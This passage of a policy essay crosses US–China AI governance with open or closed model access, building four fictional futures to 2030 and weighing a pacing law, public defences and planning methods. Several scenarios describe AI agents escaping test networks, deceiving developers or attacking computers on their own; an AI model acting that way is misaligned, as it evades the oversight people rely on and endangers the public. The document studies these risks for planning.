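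An agreement could also limit who may build AI. In Brandt and Segal's survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, 43 percent of respondents expected a binding treaty to concentrate frontier capability. Plan A is meant to have the opposite effect, because the leading companies have to wait at the capability limit while others use the leaders' published algorithms to catch up. Krier compares this to calling rent control a way of supplying more housing, and argues that companies will invent less if they have to share their results. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because it wants fewer new algorithms. The two governments' control over the supply of chips is a more serious problem, because both would have reasons to favour their own companies over newcomers from elsewhere.

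A single event could also move both axes. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments would panic and ban open models after the first serious AI-assisted attack. Such an attack could also frighten the major powers into agreeing on common rules, even if neither change caused the other.

### How openness could support an agreement

The best reply is that openness lets each side see what the other is doing. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of the evaluation group METR, describes how hard it is to see inside AI companies today. When METR studied the risks at leading companies, it had to justify every question in advance and could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies could also remove information before publication. A friend of the writer compared the process to inspecting a building by asking the owner whether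 they knew of any unlocked doors.

If the research were public, outsiders could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Regulators could write simpler rules because they could see whether a company was following them. Each government would also have less reason to fear that its rival had made a secret breakthrough.

That reassurance depends on agreed limits, because in the simple race model discussed earlier, rivals who know exactly how close they are may cut safety even further.

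Public research can reveal a secret lead much better than open weights can. A country could publish one strong model and keep a stronger one hidden, and its rival would learn little about how either was trained. The argument that openness builds trust therefore supports open research much more than open weights. But open research would be hard to achieve, because companies would lose valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead.

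### The hardest corner to sustain

Aligned governance with open models at the frontier is the hardest combination to sustain, because treaty members cannot recall a dangerous model once a developer has published it and can only prevent the next one. A treaty that keeps models closed may also collapse, but its members can tighten inspections when they discover a problem. Closed models without a treaty are also fragile, since one company can start publishing its models, but each government has its own security reasons to stop that.

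Combining shared rules with open research would be more stable if states agreed on when developers could publish a model, instead of trying to make every model open immediately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports investment in public preparedness, and openness where people can manage the risks. Under a shared version of this policy, the strongest models would stay closed until they passed common tests and defences were ready. Every country with a leading developer would have to take part. Developers could release models earlier if the safeguards survived modification.

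The delay would have to match the danger, from a few months for hacking to perhaps years for biological weapons. Harmless models would need no delay, and states could leave them open whether or not they had agreed on rules for anything else. The two axes are therefore nearly independent for harmless models, but more closely linked the more dangerous the models are.

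## Four futures to 2030, worked out and used to test two policies

Crossing governance alignment with model access gives four futures, each starting from the world of December 2026. They are worked examples, not forecasts, and all events from 2027 onwards are fictional.

A future counts as aligned here if, by the end of 2030, the United States and China require the same tests of their strongest models and can check each other's results. It counts as open if the best downloadable model trails the best closed model on sale by seven months or less, roughly the largest recent estimate of that gap. It counts as closed if the gap is a year or more.

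All four futures assume that a few American and Chinese companies build all the frontier models, and that AI keeps improving fast but without a sudden leap. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the economy, and the middle one fits the second assumption. On that path, GDP rises 8 percent and employment in cognitive work falls 4 percent by 2030.

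The futures also leave out the two policies being tested. The aligned futures need some regulation by definition, so their agreements cover only what developers may release, not how companies use models internally, where much of the proposed American law would apply.

### Aligned and open

In May 2027, criminals use a modified open-weight model to shut down hospital computers in several American and Chinese cities. Each government uses the new incident channel to tell the other that it was also attacked. By mid-2028 the two governments have agreed on common tests of a model's ability to hack, design pathogens and evade human control. A developer may publish a model's weights six months after the model passes the tests and goes on sale. The EU accepts the same tests in 2029, and by 2030 the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one.

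Once a model's weights are public, American and Chinese laboratories can easily repeat each other's tests on it without entering each other's data centres. But these checks come too late to stop the release of a model that should have failed.

The most likely failure is that a test carried out in good faith misses a risk. In 2030 a hobbyist might discover that a certified model can learn to design pathogens with a few days of extra training. The agreement would probably survive one such discovery if nobody had used the model for an attack, but the two governments would want much longer delays afterwards.

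### Aligned and closed

In August 2027 an AI agent escapes from an American company's test network and disrupts payments in Shanghai for four days. This would be worse than the escapes of summer 2026, which also involved models from Google and Meta, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

In early 2028, Washington and Beijing adopt an easily monitored ban on publishing any new model above an agreed level of hacking ability. A new American president takes office in January 2029 and adds common safety tests, which visiting inspectors may observe. Chinese developers earn money by selling access to their models, and by 2030 the best downloadable model is 18 months behind the best closed one.

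The main danger here is that the few who control the strongest models abuse their position. The two governments might use the tests to keep out a promising Indian or European developer. A company might also run a stronger model internally than any it has submitted for testing, and the inspectors would have no right to look for it.

### Fragmented and open

This future requires the fewest surprises. The US–China dialogue meets twice in 2027 and produces no rules. Chinese developers keep publishing their models, which that year reach the hacking ability of the best closed models of late 2026. In 2028, the US government bars its contractors from using Chinese models, while companies in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria build on them. By 2029, criminal gangs run automated attacks all day. Banks and large technology companies mostly keep the attackers out, but schools, town councils and small hospitals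 do not. In 2030, the gap between open and closed models is three months, and forty countries have AI laws, most with their own tests.

Steady losses are more likely here than a single catastrophe. The worst case is an engineered disease, because someone trying to make one could get help from a model that no company was monitoring. A ban on open models would then come too late.

### Fragmented and closed

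The American government has already shown how this future could begin. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Suppose it restricts models again in late 2027, after Chinese spies steal a model's weights, and keeps the limits in place. In 2028, the Chinese government orders its developers to stop publishing their best models because American military contractors have been using them. From 2029, the armed forces and intelligence agencies on both sides get each new model first. By 2030, the best downloadable model is 18 months behind the best one on sale, and the public does not know how far the best one on sale is behind the best in existence.

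An accident inside a secret project is the most likely failure. Employees who saw a model misbehave would have few outsiders to tell, and their managers would fear falling behind a rival whose progress they could only guess at. If the model then attacked foreign computers on its own, the other government might mistake this for a deliberate attack.

### How the futures differ, and how to recognise them early

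| Future | Who can use the strongest models | Who enforces rules | What keeps people safe | Where innovation happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and open | Customers at once, anyone after six months | National agencies using common tests | Testing, and time to prepare before publication | Small firms and universities in many countries |
| Aligned and closed | Approved organisations, and the public through an interface with safeguards | National agencies, with foreign observers | Monitoring of users, and the power to withdraw a model | A few large companies and their partners |
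| Fragmented and open | Customers at once, anyone after about three months | Each government in its own market | Repaired software, backups, police and doctors | Start-ups everywhere, often using Chinese models |
| Fragmented and closed | Armed forces, intelligence agencies and favoured domestic companies | National security officials | Secrecy, fear of retaliation and each developer's own controls | Two separate national industries |

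The early signs below have thresholds that an outsider could check. The thresholds are judgements, and a planner should set them before the events to avoid adjusting them afterwards.

| Future | Early signs |
|---|---|
| Aligned and open | American and Chinese agencies publish results from the same test of the same model by the end of 2028. The gap stays at seven months or less for a year after common tests begin. |
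| Aligned and closed | American and Chinese bans on publishing dangerous models take effect within 12 months of each other. Inspectors from one country observe a test in the other by the end of 2029. |
| Fragmented and open | The US–China AI dialogue goes 12 months without a meeting. The gap averages less than four months over a year. At least two Chinese developers publish their best model within three months of selling it. |
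| Fragmented and closed | A government keeps a leading model from foreign customers for more than 90 days. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all go 12 months without publishing a new top model, and no agreement requires it. |

A single sign can mislead. Chinese developers might stop publishing their models because they need the income from selling access, not because of hostility between states. The gap between open models and the frontier is also hard to interpret when the leading companies hold back releases. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by late November 2026. Such a pause makes open models look closer to the frontier even though they have not improved.

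### Testing Amodei's proposed legislation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026. His reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what models can do. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to bring this about, while rejecting a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter essay. It has five elements:

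- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, look for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
- **Evaluators inside companies.** Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described, much as supervisors do in banks.
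- **A waiting period.** A much stronger model may not help to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Capability thresholds.** An agency stops companies from training or deploying more capable models until their safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but Johnson reports that he prefers blocking models that lack safeguards, because it gives companies a reason to build safer ones. A federal body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could make the decisions. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied could still face lawsuits for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions but considers Anthropic's own standard of safety badly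 inadequate.

#### What the wait would cost

The waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because a company can keep using its older model. Suppose the next model would take six months to build with the older model's help, and the newest model makes the work 1.5 times as fast. A company that uses the newest model at once finishes in four months. With a 90-day wait, it does half the work in the first three months and the other half in the next two, so it finishes one month later. In general, if the newest model makes the work *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* delays it by *w*(1 − 1/*k*), provided that the work would take longer than *w* with the older model.

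The true value of *k* is uncertain. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That figure presumably compares AI help with no AI help, so the advantage of one model over the model before it is probably smaller.

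Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that over six generations of models this would delay a catastrophe by 84 days if research stopped completely during each wait, and by only 28 days if research continues and *k* is 1.5. Häggström thinks Amodei should accept longer waits whether or not competitors do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days but is not willing to adopt it alone, which shows why the wait needs a law.

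The same problem exists between countries. If the law took effect at the start of 2028, an American company that built a model every five months would finish its seventh after 35 months, near the end of 2030. A Chinese company that took four months per model would finish its seventh after 28 months. The law would shorten the American lead by seven months, and Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. The seven-month estimate is probably too high, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would slow down too. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips. Still, in either fragmented future, American officials would face strong pressure to shorten the wait.

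Open models could also make the wait pointless. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model with the same score on a general index. If that closed model had been under a 90-day wait, other developers could have used Kimi to improve their own models for up to 26 days before the wait ended.

#### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

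Part of this argument is wrong, since the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model to read invoices would not need an embedded evaluator. The waiting period would even help companies that are behind, because only a much stronger model has to wait. Sacks's argument is stronger for a newcomer approaching the frontier, which would take on the costs of testing and evaluators before it had the income of Anthropic or OpenAI. The agency's power to block training could also favour established companies if its staff came from them or relied on their advice.

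VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly ones that people can download and alter. A law that exempts small models avoids most of Sacks's objection but misses the dangerous ones that people can alter. If the law covers them, he is largely right about the costs. A sensible compromise would be to exempt models by tested ability instead of size, and to have the government pay for smaller firms' tests.

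Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay, arguing that the company winning the race should not decide how the industry regulates itself. The November plan partly answers this by giving the decisions to Congress and an agency. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that OpenAI's proposal names no enforcer, so it is more open to Karpf's objection than Amodei's law is.

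### Testing public spending on defences

Under the second policy, a government pays engineers to find and fix flaws in widely used software and to install the fixes at hospitals, schools and water companies. It also pays laboratories to test wastewater and patient samples for unfamiliar diseases.

Anthropic's experience suggests how much there is to fix. Parekh reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its own models found many of them. These issues may not all have been serious. A small hospital, however, has neither the models nor the staff to attempt anything similar.

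The value of faster repair depends on when attackers get an equally strong model. In the earlier example, fixes were ready after three months and a slow organisation took six more to install them. Suppose public engineers cut those six months to two. The table shows how many months the organisation would be exposed.

| Future | When attackers get the ability | Exposure without help | Exposure with help |
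|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and open | After 6 months | 3 months | None |
| Aligned and closed | After 18 months | None | None |
| Fragmented and open | After 3 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Fragmented and closed, criminals | After 18 months | None | None |
| Fragmented and closed, a rival state | After 6 months | 3 months | None |

The spending saves the most time in the fragmented and open future, although it does not close the window there. To close it, the government would also have to give defenders earlier access to closed models or speed up the writing of fixes. In the aligned and closed future, the programme makes no difference to this calculation, but it would still help if somebody stole a model. It would also make it harder for an AI agent to escape by breaking into outside systems.

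The value of disease monitoring depends less on which future arrives. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 30 days earlier leaves doctors with one sixty-fourth as many cases when they start to respond (six doublings, and 2⁶ = 64). This holds for natural diseases as well as engineered ones, so the money is useful even if nobody ever uses AI to engineer a disease. But a country that detects a new disease early still needs tests, protective equipment and eventually a vaccine, and an outbreak can begin in a country with no monitoring.

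### Which policy depends on the future

| Future | Legislation works because | Legislation fails because | Defences work because | Defences fail because |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and open | China can adopt the same wait, so neither side loses ground | No agency can stop people from retraining a published model | Six months is enough to repair most important software | An engineered disease can spread despite early detection |
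| Aligned and closed | Evaluators see the internal models that the agreement leaves out | The agency may protect the few existing companies | Repairs limit the damage if a model leaks or escapes | They do nothing about abuse of power, and voters may cut a programme when they see no attacks |
| Fragmented and open | Evaluators can still catch dangers inside American companies | It has no power over Chinese developers, and the wait reduces the American lead | Slow organisations are exposed for much less time | Attackers still get a two-month window |
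| Fragmented and closed | Evaluators may be the only outsiders who see the strongest models | The government enforcing the law also wants to win the race, and may keep evaluators out | Repairs protect against a rival state's hackers | Intelligence agencies may keep flaws secret to use them, and a laboratory accident can still happen |

The legislation depends more on which future arrives, though some of its elements do so less than others. The waiting period works well if China adopts one too and is hard to sustain otherwise. The power to block a release matters little while the strongest open models are Chinese. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators are useful in all four futures because a model can escape or deceive its developer whether or not anyone else can download it. Congress could therefore pass those two elements first and let the agency set the length of the waiting period according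 to what other countries do.

Public defences have some value in all four futures and need no treaty. They protect people from misuse better than from an AI system that its own developer cannot control. The two policies are poor substitutes for each other, because a government would know little about the models inside its own companies without the law, and its hospitals would be open to attack with foreign models without the defences.

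### A sudden jump in 2028

The four futures assume steady progress. Suppose instead that in mid-2028 an American company trains a model that makes AI research six times as fast as the previous model did. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but may soon be able to. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. With a model like the one supposed here, the economy might follow the extreme path that Korinek and colleagues modelled, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. On that path, GDP grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

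After a jump, an access gap of the same number of months means a larger gap in ability. If research at the frontier runs six times as fast, an open model that is three months behind lags by what used to be 18 months of progress. Measured in months, the world would look as open as before, although people outside the leading company would have far weaker AI.

Governments would cope best in the **aligned and closed** future. By the formula above, a 90-day wait now adds two and a half months to each model instead of one, so a law with a fixed wait slows research more when research speeds up. If the United States and China both had such a law, building a model would take three and a half months instead of one, and the governments could agree on a longer wait. But companies would also gain much more by secretly ignoring the wait, because they could build three models in the time a compliant company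 took to build one. Inspectors in this future check only releases, so the governments would have to extend their agreement to internal research within weeks.

In **aligned and open**, the agreed tests would soon be out of date. Six months' notice is enough to prepare for an ordinary new model, but perhaps not for one that contains three years of progress. The two governments would probably suspend publication, turning this into the aligned and closed future. If they couldn't agree to that, each would have to decide alone whether to trust the other's developers.

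**Fragmented and open** would probably become closed as well, even without any agreement. The leading company would gain more from using its model for research than from selling access, and keeping the model private would stop competitors from training their own models on its answers. Washington would also have an obvious reason to take control. But if the jump came from a cheap method that was already published, many developers could make the same jump, and no government could slow them all down.

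In the **fragmented and closed** future, the arrangement of power changes least but the danger grows most. The American government would probably choose the waiver, letting research run with little supervision, rather than wait and give a Chinese competitor time to catch up. Beijing might hear rumours of the jump without knowing its size, and could attack the data centres before the lead became permanent.

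Both open futures therefore tend to become closed after a jump. A planner who expects AI to automate its own research before 2030 should spend more effort on the closed futures than the gap at the end of 2026 would suggest. Open models kept up during the recent period of fast progress, but the leading companies were then selling access to most of their best models, and a company with a sudden large lead might not.

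Public defences also respond to a jump, but some much more slowly than others. A much stronger model could find software flaws and write fixes within hours if its owner let defenders use it. Hospitals would still need time to install the fixes without interrupting treatment, and a disease-monitoring network needs laboratories and trained staff, which take years to put in place. Laboratories funded in 2027 would be working by the time they were needed, but money that a government approved in 2028, after the jump, would buy little protection before 2030.

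## What is known about whether scenario matrices improve decisions

Few researchers have checked whether testing a policy in four futures leads people to make better choices. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on scenario planning and managers' judgement, all conducted with students.

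Success stories are weak evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. Shell's response to the 1973 oil crisis made the method famous, but one company's success can have many causes. Phadnis and colleagues also cite a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but that could be because successful companies can afford more planning.

### What the experiments found

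People tend to be overconfident when they make forecasts, expecting too narrow a range of outcomes. Supporters of scenario planning hope that considering several different futures will widen that range.

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reported experiments in which, according to Phadnis and colleagues, business students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each estimate. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios. The experiments had no control group, so the students might have done the same after just thinking about the question again.

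In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group and got the opposite result. They asked psychology students to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate over the next five decades. Students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who did not.

The third experiment tested framing bias, in which the wording of a choice affects the decision. For example, a plan may sound better with a 90 percent chance of success than with a 10 percent chance of failure. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 graduate management students and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the second result may only mean that they liked the method.

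Phadnis and colleagues then ran three studies with experts and real decisions, using four scenarios built from crossed axes. In one, experts judged 15 possible investments at an American port. Each expert first said whether the port should make each investment, and how confident they were. In the morning, the experts split into groups that each worked on one scenario, and in the afternoon they compared results across all the scenarios. Then they answered the same questions again.

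The experts changed about 70 percent of their answers, but their average confidence only rose from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. How their answers changed depended partly on the scenario they had studied. Of the changed judgements about investments that suited an expert's scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, while 69 percent of those about investments that were wasteful in that scenario became less favourable. An official who works on only one scenario from the AI matrix will probably end up favouring the policies that suit it.

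Scenarios had the least effect on experts who had been certain of an answer beforehand. These experts changed their answer only 37 percent of the time.

In another of the studies, 27 experts at a federal transport agency chose between funding specific projects and more flexible ways to invest. The least flexible option made up 65 percent of their choices before the workshop and 50 percent after it. A comparable shift in AI policy would be from a law with a fixed waiting period to one that lets an agency adjust the period.

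These studies are the best evidence that scenarios change decisions, but they do not show that scenarios improve them. The investments were meant to serve for 30 years, so nobody yet knows which choices were right. The studies also had no control group, so a day of discussion with other experts might have had the same effect without scenarios.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students the past sales of six products and asked them to forecast sales for the next week. Some students also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The sales figures were artificial and varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. The students' forecasts differed from 125 by an average of 17 units without scenarios and about 24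 with them. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence.

Goodwin and colleagues think that the students focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure, such as the best case after a week of high sales, and discounted the other. The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because the sales were random and no story could have helped to predict them. Still, planners could easily make the same mistake with AI. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, scenarios with open model access will seem more likely, even if the long-run gap between open and closed models has not changed.

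### Four futures that add up to 150 percent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts over many years, found that scenario exercises led experts to assign too much probability to too many outcomes. If a planner divides each AI axis at a single point, exactly one of the four futures must come true by 2030, so their probabilities should total 100 percent. An official who hears the four stories and estimates the likelihood of each one right after hearing it may give estimates that total more than that.

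| Future | Official's answer | Answer divided by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and open | 15% | 10% |
| Aligned and closed | 30% | 20% |
| Fragmented and open | 60% | 40% |
| Fragmented and closed | 45% | 30% |
| Total | 150% | 100% |

Each answer sounds reasonable, but they cannot all be right. When the official thinks about one story, reasons to believe it come to mind more easily than reasons to believe the other three. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that the experts almost always worked out the odds as if their own interpretation of the world were correct. A scenario exercise gives them four interpretations to adopt in turn.

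The mistake can change a decision. Suppose a programme to repair software costs €50 million and would save €100 million, but only in the fragmented and open future. The programme is worth funding if that future is more than 50 percent likely, so it passes at the official's estimate of 60 percent but not at the corrected figure of 40 percent.

Dividing by 1.5 corrects the total, but the individual figures may still be wrong, because the official may have exaggerated one future more than another. It is better to ask about one axis at a time. Suppose the official gives aligned governance a 20 percent chance, and open models a 30 percent chance if governance is aligned and a 60 percent chance if it is fragmented. The four futures then get 6 percent (aligned, open), 14 percent (aligned, closed), 48 percent (fragmented, open) and 32 percent (fragmented, closed). Figures worked out this way always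 add up to 100, and they allow the chance of open models to depend on governance.

### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it can never make it more probable. Compare two statements about 2030:

- The United States and China require the same safety tests.
- Criminals shut down hospitals in both countries, the two governments warn each other through their incident channel, and they then agree to require the same safety tests.

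The shorter statement is more likely because it covers every way the two rivals could come to share tests, including the one described in the longer statement. If the attack has a 30 percent chance, the warnings a 50 percent chance after an attack, and the agreement a 40 percent chance after both, the longer statement has a 6 percent chance of being true (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). Many people would still find it more believable, because it explains why the rivals would cooperate.

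Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and it grows with the length of the story. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 percent.

Schoemaker argues that scenario planning works by using the conjunction fallacy against overconfidence. A manager who has dismissed a future as nearly impossible reads a vivid account of it and starts to take it seriously. This helps if the manager had underestimated its probability. Someone who already took all four futures seriously may end up overestimating the probability of each, which might partly explain why the experiments disagree.

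Many practitioners reply that probability is the wrong test. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues argue that scenarios should be plausible rather than probable, because nobody can judge probabilities under deep uncertainty. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire finds support for this in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who rated outcomes by how surprising they would be. Unlike probabilities, these ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a planner can consistently rate all four futures as unsurprising.

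This is a good defence of using scenarios to discover what could go wrong. It is weaker when a government has to divide a budget, because spending most of the money on one future treats that future as more likely or more damaging than the others, even if nobody writes down a number.

### Is a two-by-two grid too simple?

Planners interpret the matrix in different ways, even within a single school of scenario planning. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* describes it as harder to use well than it looks. Evidence that one team's workshop worked may therefore not apply to another team that drew the same grid.

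A grid also doesn't show differences that fall outside its axes, such as those between the UK government's Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Because the four boxes are the same size, people may treat the futures as equally likely, even when most experts expect fragmented governance.

A practitioner with 20 years of experience, quoted by Resilience, calls scenarios "often profoundly unhelpful" to organisations trying to change. Usually only some of the staff take part, and they then have to explain their conclusions to colleagues, who may feel they can't see how those conclusions were reached.

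That objection can also count in favour of a simple grid. People can remember four named worlds and draw them for a colleague in a minute, but they could not do that with the 512 combinations the Centre for Future Generations started from. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, teaches the matrix as a short series of steps that staff can follow without hiring a specialist. In Phadnis and colleagues' workshops, a single slide showed how every investment had performed in every scenario. The experts used it to pick the investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

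Another approach also uses a small set of scenarios, but starts from what decision-makers already assume. Ramirez and colleagues call these unstated assumptions a "ghost scenario", and build the other scenarios to challenge it. The Finnish food company Fazer listed 15 of its assumptions and found it had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its emissions. The new scenarios made its managers consider what would happen if the crops it depends on failed. The evidence is two case studies written partly by managers at the companies involved, so it shows that the approach is practical but not that it led to better decisions.

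The British insurer Unum used the same approach and arrived at two central questions: whether AI would replace workers or create skilled jobs, and how much the government would intervene. It wrote four scenarios, including the ghost scenario. Even planners who dislike starting with a grid may therefore find it sensible to end with a small set of scenarios built around two questions. For AI policy at the end of 2026, the ghost scenario is probably the fragmented and open future, since it needs the fewest changes. One assumption behind it is that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models, and planners could test this first.

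### Probability forecasts

Other people can check a forecast because it gives a number and a date. In October, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

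| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
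| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Forecasters sometimes do better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and models reached 82 percent. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead. A plan for 2030 needs four-year forecasts, in which small errors about the speed of progress have longer to build up.

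The misses in Todd's list are also less independent than they look, because most of them happened when AI progressed faster than forecasters expected. Almost none of the questions were about treaties or the publication of models. Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting political events, so their poor record on AI benchmarks is not a strong reason to distrust their forecasts of whether the United States and China will reach an agreement.

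People can also score a scenario if it contains numbers and dates. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI taking over its own development, contained many of both. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the people behind the story, found in February that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. This is consistent with the rule about detail, because the scoring measured whether the story had the right speed, and its exact sequence of events was always unlikely.

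Forecasts have also become much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But it is still unclear how well these systems handle the conditional questions a planner needs answered to compare policies across four futures, such as how a US–China agreement would affect the chance that open models fall a year behind.

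### Role-played simulation

In a role-played simulation, people act as the governments and companies in a scenario and decide what to do next. Intelligence Rising is one such game, about the race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what its facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

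Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams for the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two policy actions and decided which AI research to fund, without knowing what the other teams had chosen. Teams could keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then worked out the consequences, partly by rolling dice.

In games where all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model and is a warning for plans that rely on open research to build trust. Governments mostly reacted to problems after companies had caused them. Near the end of a game, the side that was behind often launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

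Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In the games that went well, states usually cooperated, and some of these games included a pause before AI became too advanced. Games were most likely to go well when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

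These results are suggestive, but the game's rules may have produced some of them. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which reminded everyone that cheating was possible. Players also knew the game would end soon, so a team that cheated on the last turn had little punishment to fear, whereas real governments have to keep dealing with each other. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality and built the game so that companies would outpace passive governments.

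The evidence has other weaknesses, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the study. They filled out the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were Europeans or Americans with an interest in AI risk, so the study shows how such people imagine Chinese leaders would behave. The facilitators believe the game changed players' minds, but the study did not measure whether it did, or whether anyone made better decisions afterwards.

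The games are also much more informative about governance than about access. The companies in them were large ones such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and the researchers admit that the rise of companies that publish their models was hard to include. A game about access would need a team that makes its money by publishing models, as Moonshot does, and rules that let other teams copy what it releases.

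### What each tool adds

| Tool | What it can do that the others cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario matrix | Compare one policy side by side in very different worlds, including unlikely ones | Gives no odds, and makes unlikely stories feel likely |
| Probability forecasts | Show how much weight each future deserves, and reveal afterwards who was wrong | Cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask |
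| Role-played simulation | Show how people respond when their rivals make a move they did not expect | Depends heavily on the rules and the players |

Scenario matrices and forecasts can be used together to assess the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law. Planners can use the matrix to see that the waiting period's success depends on China adopting one too, but not to judge how likely that is. Forecasters could estimate that probability for 2028 and revise it as talks succeed or fail.

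Neither tool shows what American officials would do if China agreed to a wait and then seemed to cheat. They might shorten their own wait immediately, demand inspections or do nothing until the evidence was clear. Playing a game for a few hours with people who have worked in both governments could reveal responses that the law's drafters had not considered. Congress could then decide in advance who may shorten the wait and what evidence they need.
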